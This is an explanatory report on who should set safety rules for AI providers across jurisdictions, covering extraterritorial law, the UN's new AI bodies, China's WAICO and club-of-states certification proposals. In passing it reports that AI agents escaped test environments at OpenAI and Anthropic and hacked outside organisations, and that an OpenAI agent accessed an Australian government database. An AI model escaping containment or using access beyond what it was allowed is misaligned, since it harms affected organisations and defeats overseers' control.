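# Who should set safety rules for AI providers when governments disagree

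## What is in dispute and who has legal power now

An AI provider is a company that develops an AI model and offers it to users, either directly or through other firms that build the model into their own products. The best-known providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, offer much the same model in many countries. Those countries have different laws on what a company may publish, and their governments disagree about how much danger from AI to accept. No world regulator settles these differences. Proposals for dealing with them range from creating a new international agency to leaving things roughly as they are.

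Most of the argument is about a provider's safety protocols, which are the tests, limits, refusals, monitoring and reporting it applies to a model. Before a release, the company's staff and sometimes outsiders test whether the model can do dangerous things, such as help someone break into a computer network. Some do "red-teaming", which means acting as an attacker to try to make the model misbehave. The company then trains the model to refuse certain requests, restricts who can use the riskiest functions, and watches for misuse after the release. Many companies also write down in advance what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of ability. A level that triggers a duty or a ban is called a risk threshold, and companies or governments can define it by capability, computing power or expected harm.

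Twelve companies published or updated a plan of this kind in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that over 100 experts helped to produce. The plans differ in the risks they cover, where they set thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. They are still mostly voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law. Before a release, there is also no established way to check a company's own judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

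One model falls under many countries' laws because of how providers deliver it. A carmaker can build a different car for each market, but an AI provider usually trains one very expensive model, runs it in a limited number of data centres and serves users everywhere over the internet. A single reply may involve a company in California, a computer in Ireland and a reader in Delhi, and all three governments may claim authority over it. The provider can add a filter for one country, but the underlying model's capabilities stay the same.

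### Two disagreements

Governments are having at least two separate arguments about AI safety rules, and an institution that could help with one might be useless for the other.

One dispute is over content rules, which are rules on what a model may say or produce, such as whether it may mock a religion or criticise a ruling party. Any harm falls mostly on people in the country where someone reads the answer. Two governments can agree fully about an answer's effects and still disagree about whether to allow it, because they value free expression, public order and religious feeling differently.

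The other argument is about how dangerous a model may be before its provider must add safeguards or hold it back. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the disease can spread beyond the country that licensed the model, so strict rules in one country give it only partial protection if its neighbour's rules are lax. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) conclude in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation may fail to manage such risks even inside the country that adopts it, because AI products can be reached from abroad and the effects of accidents and misuse also cross borders.

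*What should be internationalised in AI governance?* gives some support for treating the two separately. It sorts nine policy areas by how much they gain from international rules, based on whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can move to the laxest country, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national rules can work together. It rates model testing, incident monitoring and risk management protocols as strong candidates, and data privacy and bias reduction as weak or mixed ones. The paper is only indirect evidence about speech rules, which are not among the nine areas, and one of its strong candidates, tracing where a text or picture came from, does concern content.

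*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), an analysis of AI governance documents that reach beyond a single country, describes a pattern of "same terminology, different values". Everyone endorses privacy, autonomy and non-discrimination, but national and regional context shapes how much weight each gets. A provider can therefore learn rather little about what its model is allowed to output from a signature on a common list of principles.

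Some cases don't fit this division neatly. A rule against explaining how to culture a pathogen looks like a content rule, but its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. Political propaganda produced in one country can do damage in another. Governments may disagree about the facts of a risk, such as how much a model helps an attacker, but they may also accept different amounts of danger in exchange for the same benefits. Bengio and colleagues expect acceptable thresholds to vary between regions for this reason. The useful test is where the harm occurs and whether one government can protect its own people by acting alone.

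### Five powers that "setting the rules" can mean

A proposal for some body to "set the rules for AI" can mean very different things. Ho and colleagues list eight jobs that international institutions might do, including building frontier models (the most capable at a given time) and sharing access to them. For the narrower matter of regulating providers, it helps to distinguish five powers.

| Power | What its holder does | Who holds it over AI providers now |
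|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Finds out what models can do and how likely they are to cause harm | Providers, government institutes, international expert panels |
| Writing a standard | Describes what a careful provider should do | Standards bodies, governments, groups of states, providers |
| Certifying | Examines a country, company or model and formally finds that it meets a standard | Some private auditors; no international body for the safety of frontier models |
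| Making binding law | Turns a standard into a legal duty | National governments and the European Union |
| Enforcing | Investigates, fines, blocks or bans | National authorities and the European Commission |

The powers lower in the table are harder for governments to give away. A government loses little by letting an international panel assess evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, has advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no policy recommendations. A government would give up much more by letting outsiders shut down a product. Someone who wants the United Nations to "set the rules" and someone who thinks the idea absurd may be thinking of different rows.

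No international body currently has the power to make binding law for AI providers or to enforce it. The European Union comes closest, since its law binds companies directly in 27 countries. But its members gave it that power over their own common market, and for a provider it works like one large government. Elsewhere, Oweke complains in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, there is a patchwork of principles, resolutions, summits and a convention, each of which is limited in scope, closed to some countries, unenforceable, or some combination of these. Oweke, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, does not oppose international rules. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, also finds that most international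 institutions lack the means to constrain either states or the industry.

This is partly because international rules reach companies mainly through states, with limited exceptions. A treaty is a promise between governments. Even if a hundred of them sign one that forbids some kind of AI model, a company that builds such a model has generally broken no law until the government with power over it writes the ban into national law. Even UN Security Council sanctions on a company depend on national authorities and banks to freeze its money.

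National governments have the legal authority, but they may not be able to use it well. Chatham House notes that regulators mostly lack the computers and staff to examine a frontier model themselves, so they rely on what developers tell them or choose to show them. Companies therefore partly control how governments can use their authority.

### How a state reaches a foreign company

For nearly every government, regulating frontier AI means regulating foreign developers. According to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, 64.5% of the notable AI models developed in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China.

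Lawyers distinguish a state's power to make its law apply to a person or company, its power to bring them before its courts, and its power to compel obedience. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014) describes the grounds on which a state can claim that its law applies. The most familiar ground is territory, which lets a state regulate what happens inside its borders, including the sale of a chatbot subscription to a resident. Another is nationality, which lets a state regulate its own companies wherever they act. The United States therefore has a claim over an American provider's business in India that Brazil, for example, does not.

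A state may also regulate conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a "substantial effect" within its territory, according to the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary of the law by a private body of American lawyers. The fourth version, reproduced on the open casebook site H2O, drops the words about intention and covers only conduct that has such an effect. Almost any country could probably make this argument about a model with hundreds of millions of users.

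AI legislation already has explicit extraterritorial reach, meaning that it applies to companies or conduct outside the jurisdiction that passed it. *Article 2* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Another clause, as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends the Act to foreign providers of AI systems whose output people use in the EU.

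Governments can claim legal power over foreign AI providers more easily than they can enforce it. Enforcement is mainly territorial, as the American Society of International Law explains. An American court can go after assets in the United States, but American officials may not seize property abroad to satisfy its judgment, and police may not investigate or make arrests in another country without that country's consent. A government's ability to enforce its rules against a foreign provider therefore depends on what the provider keeps in that government's territory, such as bank accounts, offices, data centres or employees. To ensure that it has someone to enforce its rules against, the EU requires foreign suppliers to appoint a representative inside the Union, according to Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide*.

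Most governments' strongest leverage over AI providers is probably market access, meaning permission to sell in a country or to buy from it. It works even on a provider with no assets in the country, if the provider wants customers there. China's rules on generative AI, for example, give regulators no authority to audit a service based abroad, as Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* notes. But they allow "technical measures" against a foreign service that fails to comply, which in practice can mean blocking it.

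A current case in Brussels shows the limits of these powers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organisations. The European Commission began asking questions, which *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described as the first enforcement test of the Act. Citing the same report, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) says that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the EU's AI Office found them insufficient. Lawyers object that the Act exempts research and therefore does not cover testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Act allows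 fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The EU's power over a model on its market is fairly clear, but its power over a foreign laboratory's work before a model goes on sale is uncertain. That uncertainty matters much more for rules about risk than for rules about content. A dangerous model can do damage before it has any customers, whereas a forbidden answer has its effect when someone in the country reads it, and by then the provider is effectively operating there.

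Several states can have a good claim over the same act and may make incompatible demands. Under the third *Restatement*, each state should weigh the other's interest against its own and give way if the other's is clearly greater. But the US Supreme Court has declined to apply that section and has called such case-by-case balancing "too complex to prove workable". No authority above the states settles these conflicts, so the company has to choose which demand to obey.

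### An invented provider with two decisions to make

Suppose a provider called Pelham has its headquarters in California and offers one model, which people use in the United States, the European Union, China and India. The United States can regulate Pelham wherever it does business because it is an American company. But according to Oweke, the White House's proposed AI framework still needs legislation from Congress. In the EU, Pelham has a representative and paying customers, and it must obey the AI Act. In China it has users but no office, and the authorities can block its service. India's 2025 AI guidelines are not binding, but they build on existing laws that are.

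Pelham first has to decide how its model should respond when a user asks about a political event that one of the four governments forbids companies to discuss. An accurate reply would take a paragraph and be uncontroversial in the other three places. Pelham can let the model reply and perhaps lose a market, withhold the reply from users in that one country (geoblocking), or have the model refuse the question everywhere.

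The other decision is about releasing Pelham's next model, which is better at nearly everything, including biology. In a trial, people without laboratory training who used the model got somewhat further in planning a biological weapon than people who had only a search engine. They did not complete a plan, and Pelham's testers disagree about whether the difference would matter in a real attempt. The model also helps scientists design vaccines. One of the four governments would accept a release with extra safeguards, another wants a delay, and the other two have no rule that clearly applies. If Pelham releases the model in only one jurisdiction, people in the other three still face the danger.

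The release decision is invented, but companies have made similar decisions on their own. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

*Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (Patrick, Singer and Velasco, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment discussion, discusses the roles that the UN, large and middle-sized powers, local governments and technology companies might play in setting rules. Four options cover most of these roles. A body open to every country could write the rules, so that states with no AI industry also have a say. A group of leading states could agree on common standards and let only the providers that meet them sell in their markets. National governments could keep making their own rules, and Pelham would follow each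 set where it applies. Or technical standards bodies and the industry could write requirements that companies would adopt and governments could make law.

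## The case for a body open to every country

The main argument for a body open to every country is legitimacy. AI can harm people in places that have no AI industry and no power over the companies that build the models. Those people should have a say in the rules, and neither a company nor a group of powerful states can claim to speak for them.

Australia had a mild version of this problem in September 2026, when its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a post from the New York University research centre NYU CIC, recounts the episode. Australia is a rich ally of the United States, where OpenAI has its headquarters. A poorer government with weaker ties to the United States would probably find it harder to get answers.

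Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue for a body open to every country in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. Both were involved in the UN's AI Advisory Body, which argued in 2023 that AI was too important to leave to a few companies or a few powerful states. They think most countries lack the capacity to regulate frontier AI and will import rules from elsewhere, "with no voice in their making". They don't expect companies to make up for this, since many ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny and liability for harm.

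Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a US-led forum on advanced AI. Critics of his plan accept that the forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise, but object that the plan doesn't mention the UN. They admit that UN processes are slow, but point out that "every country has a seat at the table".

UN Secretary-General António Guterres takes a similar view. In a speech in Geneva in July 2026, he called for a global system for governing AI and for guaranteed access to the technology for developing countries, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing. Many governments at least want to discuss the subject at the UN. NYU CIC notes that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier.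 A government that mentions AI in a speech does not necessarily want the UN to regulate it.

In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang warns that developers will gravitate towards whichever country has the weakest rules. If only some countries join a treaty, developers can avoid its rules by moving to the others. Huang also argues that equal votes in a treaty body would give developing countries leverage they lack now.

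These arguments are stronger for giving every country a seat than for giving every country an equal vote. A vote at the UN belongs to a government, which its people may not have elected, and Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with over 1.4 billion. Someone can believe that people who bear a risk deserve a say in it and still doubt that a majority of governments should be able to overrule the rest.

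Chesterman and Hall propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency with modest powers. It would maintain a global base of evidence, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments strengthen their regulators, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. Suppose the agency existed when Pelham, the invented provider, had to decide whether to release a model that helps novices plan a biological weapon. The agency might tell the four governments how to run the trial and how worrying the result was, but each government would still decide for itself whether to allow the release.

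### The UN's two new AI bodies

The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN members have a vote, set up two bodies for AI in August 2025. A June 2025 draft of their mandate, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), traces both to the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement that covers only non-military matters.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence under a three-year remit. Its 40 members come from all five of the UN's regional groups. The co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel's first report, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also found that the length of software task an AI agent can handle is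 doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from a civil society project, reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in all. That is far more countries than attend any rival forum. Tanner and colleagues describe the Dialogue as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN member states at the same table, but that seems to describe who was invited better than who attended.

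The meeting's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of it. According to CADE, the summary's recurring themes included narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating across borders. It also records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, so that developing countries can build and govern AI as well as use it. The summary creates no duties for governments or providers. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

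Six months of consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries acquire AI skills, equipment and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. In a universal body where governments hold the votes, their ranking would set the priorities, so the body may not concentrate on safety protocols.

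A supporter could reply that the two priorities overlap, because helping a regulator acquire the computers and specialists to check models is also safety work. This argument seems right for some of what developing countries want, such as trained inspectors. It is less convincing for cheaper access to models and chips, which may be very good for a country's economy without making any provider more careful.

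### What the Security Council could do

The UN General Assembly includes every member state, but on a subject like AI it can only recommend policies to them. The Security Council, which has only 15 members, can issue decisions that every UN member must carry out under the UN Charter, but it must first find a threat to international peace. A decision then needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it.

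The UN Security Council has occasionally made what amounts to world law. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 ordered all states to pass laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. On that precedent, the Council could probably order every state to forbid AI companies from helping anyone build such a weapon. Several governments complained in 2004 that the Council's 15 members were legislating for every other country. People who want a universal body because of its legitimacy would have to take that complaint seriously for AI rules too.

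On 23 September 2026 the Council held what NYU CIC calls its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France convened it as that month's president and argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's remit. Guests and governments set out their positions at the briefing, and the Council imposed no rules.

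The four guest speakers were Bengio, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents had hacked in July. All four thought the speed of AI development brought risks and regulatory problems, according to the Chinese news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) give more detail on what the speakers wanted.

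| Speaker | Request or position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Xinhua |
| Sam Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for warnings | Xinhua |
| Dario Amodei | Narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to check what models can do; common testing standards | Xinhua, ABC News |
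| France | Rules that states write together within the UN | Shang and Tan |
| United Kingdom | Safe AI, openness from companies and better protection against accidents | Shang and Tan |
| China | Freedom for each country to choose its technology, more open-source models, and no rival blocs | ABC News |
| Russia | Human control over AI, with each state deciding on the controls | Shang and Tan |
| United States | No pause in development and no new global governance structure | ABC News |

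The guests mostly asked for shared ways to measure, report and check, which governments could agree on without giving anyone authority over a company. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only France clearly asked for rules made within the UN. Britain also wants a single set of global standards but plans to pursue them through the G20.

The veto makes it especially hard to regulate AI providers, because most of the leading ones are American or Chinese and either government can block a decision aimed at its own companies. A narrow ban on using AI for biological weapons might pass, since neither country wants terrorists to have them. A general set of safety protocols has almost no chance while the United States keeps its current position.

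### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has started its own organisation outside the UN. Its premier proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai with Guterres in attendance, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

Later reports give higher numbers because more countries signed. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists eight that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. They brought the total to 37, all listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a note from a European project that follows Chinese standards. Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) reports that a spokesman for China's foreign ministry spoke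 of 38 founding members on 9 November, so one more country presumably joined in between.

After signing the agreement, a country normally has to ratify it to become a full member. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to the official text in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and Cao and Sun report that China was the first to do so. The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. No other country appears to have ratified it yet, so WAICO probably doesn't exist as a legal body.

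Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes how WAICO would work. Any state may apply to join, subject to approval by the Council, which meets in full session every year and makes the decisions that a Secretariat carries out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members to be present and must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Magliveras calculates that 13 of the original 29 signatories could carry a vote, but two-thirds of the minimum attendance of 20 rounds up to 14. If all 38 ratify, 18 could be enough, or fewer if some abstain.

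The agreement also lets WAICO accept money from companies if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. WAICO could therefore take contributions from the AI providers it might one day write standards for.

WAICO's Council could probably endorse a common safety standard. The organisation's purposes include addressing AI's risks and promoting safe and trustworthy AI, but only for civilian uses. Magliveras says one of its functions is to "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards among the main functions. Magliveras thinks the Council might even issue binding principles without a further treaty, though the functions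 he lists don't clearly give it that power. They don't include inspecting companies, certifying models or punishing violations.

Huang's post, published eight days after the signing, uses the same name for a much stronger organisation that would set binding standards for high-risk uses, monitor whether members complied and help to settle disputes. The real WAICO seems likely to spend most of its time on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries, which the foreign ministry spokesman said in November would be its focus. Governments also ranked this work first in the UN's consultation.

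WAICO represents less of the world than its name suggests. The 37 countries on SESEC's list include Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, but not India, the United States or any member of the European Union. Participants in the Brookings discussion called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" and complained that few African countries had signed. The complaint about African countries seems unfair, since ten of the first 29 signatories were African and three more African countries joined that month. SESEC more usefully asks whether an organisation whose members mostly have limited technical capacity will end up adopting Chinese-led standards.

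### Objections to universal membership

Critics often complain that universal bodies are too slow. After a Security Council debate on AI in 2025, the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, observed that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. The Global Dialogue's history supports the complaint. The General Assembly committed to it in September 2024, agreed its terms in August 2025 and opened its first two-day session in July 2026. The second session will come ten months after the first. If the Scientific Panel's figures hold, the length of task AI agents can handle will double at least once between the two sessions, and perhaps more than twice.

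Chesterman and Hall answer that nobody has to wait for unanimity. A coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies could start the agency and build legitimacy over time. They think the governments that could lead include Britain, France, Germany, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. This would certainly be faster, but it gives up much of the original argument. Until other countries joined, the agency would be a group of mostly wealthy states writing rules for everyone else, and its founders would need to explain why their group was more legitimate than Altman's. Letting any country join later partly answers this objection, and would answer it better if late joiners could reopen rules written without them.

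Huang would save time differently, by having states first agree on a general treaty and then add protocols with firmer duties as they became willing to accept them. This would include every country from the start, but the difficult questions, such as when a provider must hold back a model, would probably be settled last.

Another objection is that consensus weakens a universal body's rules, because when every government can block a text, the final version tends to contain only what the least willing one will accept. Majority voting, which WAICO allows as a fallback, avoids this, but countries that expect to lose votes can stay out or leave. WAICO's members can withdraw with a year's notice. Since the most advanced providers are in a few countries, losing one of them could matter more than the votes of a hundred others.

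Supporters can reasonably argue that a weak rule every country accepts is sometimes worth more than a strict rule that only some accept. For biological weapons, the danger comes from the most permissive country, so even a short universal ban would be useful. Amodei's proposal for narrow agreements follows roughly this logic. This reasoning does not help much with the rest of a provider's safety protocols, where governments disagree over how many tests to run and what result should stop a release.

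People in democracies may find it more alarming that authoritarian governments would vote on rules about speech. If a universal body adopted a standard for "safe" answers by majority vote, governments that jail their critics could support a definition that counts criticism of the state as harmful. Pelham might then face an international standard under which it should refuse to answer a question about a political event. This concern is plausible because WAICO's signatories include Belarus, China, Iran, Myanmar and Russia.

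The body's mandate could exclude content rules to address this concern. Chesterman and Hall's list of tasks includes no rules on speech, and Huang would limit the organisation to minimum standards that leave room for domestic policy. Russia's statement to the Security Council also suggests that some authoritarian governments care more about preventing outside interference in their own rules than about setting rules for other countries. But keeping content rules out of the mandate would take constant effort. The Scientific Panel's report already covers information and democracy, and Guterres has proposed a pledge on child safety. Nearly everyone shares that goal, but it can also be used to justify broad restrictions on model outputs.

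Ryan Nabil argues for updating existing UN bodies. One of them, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), is already working on AI benchmarks and held a workshop on testing in Geneva in July 2026. A participant in the Brookings discussion similarly suggested that the UN's most plausible role is to coordinate existing institutions, like an orchestra's conductor. Using existing bodies would avoid years of negotiation over a new treaty, a headquarters and a budget.

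Huang replies that general-purpose international bodies lack the specialised knowledge AI requires, and that the ITU can recommend standards but cannot compel anyone to follow them. The agency that Chesterman and Hall want would be almost as limited in its power to compel, since it could not license models either. They also say it could build on existing work by hosting a network of national AI institutes that is already developing shared evaluation methods. Their disagreement with Nabil is therefore mostly about staff and access. An ITU study group can publish a good benchmark, but a country without its own testers still needs someone to run the benchmark on an unreleased model.

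## The case for a group of leading states that ties market access to common standards

A smaller group could start with the governments that have frontier providers to regulate, while a universal body also has to persuade many that have none. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and only a few countries supply the specialised chips they need. If the governments with power over those companies and chips agreed on common safety protocols, the protocols could cover most frontier development long before a treaty open to 193 countries was ready.

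Such a group would also have leverage that the UN General Assembly lacks, because it could withhold the best models, the chips that run them and access to customers in rich markets. Most countries want these things, and if only those that meet the common standard can get them, governments have a reason to adopt it even though nobody can order them to.

In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That warning, if correct, gives some support for reaching an imperfect agreement among a few states soon rather than a more legitimate one much later.

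### Certifying states instead of companies

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They would create an International AI Organization, which would certify states and leave companies to national regulators. It would work as follows:

1. Each state passes laws that require licences for frontier models, for the companies that train them and for large data centres. As examples of where licensing might begin, the plan gives models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations and data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips. A company has to describe a planned model to its national regulator before building it.
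2. The organisation examines the state's laws and whether its regulator can enforce them. If both meet the international standard, it certifies the state.
3. Certified states refuse imports of products if any AI in the supply chain comes from an uncertified state.
4. Certified states also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified ones.
5. In a stronger version of the plan, a state has to write these trade bans into its own law before it can be certified.

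Suppose the United States and the EU both have certificates when Pelham, the invented provider, plans its new model. Pelham must tell the American regulator about the model and have its risks evaluated. European officials never enter Pelham's offices, but if the American regulator lets dangerous models through, the United States could lose its certificate, and all American AI companies could lose access to the European market. The EU would therefore have some influence over what happens in a foreign laboratory before a model goes on sale, a stage at which the reach of EU law is uncertain.

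Certifying states would also change what companies want from their governments. Even companies with safe models would lose their export markets if their state were uncertified, so they would have a strong reason to lobby for regulation at home. In a certified state, companies might report a careless competitor because it could put their own exports at risk.

States without the staff to inspect a provider could ask the organisation to do it for them, though they would still have to punish violations themselves. This would make membership cheaper for poorer countries.

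The cleverest part of the plan is that it requires members to enforce it. International sanctions are often weak because each government wants the others to bear the cost. Under the stronger version of the plan, a member that keeps trading with an uncertified state risks losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues point out that governments would then have to coordinate to avoid enforcement, rather than to achieve it as they normally must.

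A country's incentive to join depends on who has already joined. In an invented example, meeting the standard costs a country 10 a year and exclusion from each large member market costs it 4. If two large markets belong, exclusion costs 8 and the country does better outside. Once a third joins, exclusion costs 12 and the country should join too. If one of the three later leaves, the cost of exclusion falls back to 8 and other members have a reason to leave. Trager and colleagues warn of such a cascade, which could reduce the stronger agreement to the weaker one or destroy it.

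A 2022 study of international treaties found that those with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended economic and social effects. This gives some support to tying market access to common standards, but governments may put trade penalties mainly into agreements they already mean to keep, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are.

### Where the incentive weakens

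The threat of exclusion is least credible against the states that matter most. If the United States failed to meet the standard, the EU and other members would have to stop buying products that use American AI, which could easily hurt European businesses more than the United States. A small country with no AI industry is much easier to exclude, but excluding it does little to make frontier models safer. The scheme therefore needs US support from the start.

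Import bans would also be difficult to apply. A customs officer can find out where a car's engine was made much more easily than which AI model helped write its brake software. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Companies in most industries now use AI somewhere, so a ban on everything made with uncertified AI would cover a huge share of trade. Members could limit the ban to AI services, which would be easier to enforce but would put less pressure on uncertified states.

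Trager and colleagues expect that a country would need certification to buy AI inputs such as chips, but that exporting states would still have other reasons to refuse. A country could therefore comply fully with the standards and still not get the chips.

The organisation needs to understand frontier models to write good standards for them, but a rival government might use the organisation's staff to learn how the models work. The plan therefore leaves the inspection of leading companies to their home governments, so other countries would have to trust American officials' word about American models. A government could also recommend a standard without revealing the technical reason for it, though Trager and colleagues concede that this may persuade fewer countries.

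They would let a few states begin and others join later, though they don't consider a small group ideal. A club of aligned countries could start faster and share secrets more freely, they write, but other states would see it as less legitimate and be less likely to follow its standards. The possibility of a club might also speed up a wider negotiation, since countries that delayed would risk having the club's rules written without them.

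### Other jobs for an international body, including a power to pause

Ho and colleagues proposed four institutional models in the same year, each with a different job:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement about opportunities and risks.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards against global threats, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
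- A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to advanced AI.
- An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together to work on making AI safe.

The UN's Scientific Panel now does roughly the Commission's job. A group that ties access to standards would combine the Governance Organization with the Collaborative. This combination makes sense because states would get the Collaborative's technology in return for following the Governance Organization's rules. But the two jobs may conflict, since an organisation responsible for spreading AI widely could be more willing to approve a weak regulator.

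*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) goes further, proposing a conditional AI safety treaty that would set a threshold of computing power above which developers need close oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes, like Britain's, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

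A pause fits Pelham's case better than a trade ban. If Pelham's biological trial went badly, the institutes could stop that one project within days or weeks, while withdrawing the United States' certificate would punish every American AI company and probably take much longer. But the treaty would require governments to hand over enforcement, the power they are least willing to give up. The institutes would also need a way to settle disagreements about a test, and Pelham's own testers can't agree on what their test means.

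### The proposals of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI backed a US-led governance body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relied on a Bloomberg report. China's membership was meant to keep the two largest AI industries in regular dialogue.

The talks took a different direction a month later at the G7 summit in Évian, France, where executives from several AI companies met the leaders of the seven rich democracies on 17 June. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) by Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), citing an anonymous source who spoke to CNBC,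 reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted countries to cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and to leave China out.

The summit did not create the body. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that the summit produced no binding commitments and that several accounts called it a conversation rather than a negotiation. The compromise was a circle of "trusted partners". Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reports that selected states or companies would get advanced models if they accepted conditions on use and oversight that satisfied the United States.

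In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, Sam Altman proposed a version of the idea that was closer to Trager and colleagues' plan. His US-led forum would set safety standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). According to Al Bayan's Arabic translation of the article, countries would join by complying with the forum's rules, and companies in those countries would undergo regular audits and certification. Altman suggested starting with the countries at Évian and did not mention China.

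OpenAI returned to the subject in September, when Lehane (2026), its chief of global affairs, called for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Two weeks later, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI asked for common measurements and incident reporting, again under American leadership. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* that the United States was meanwhile exploring an AI hotline with China.

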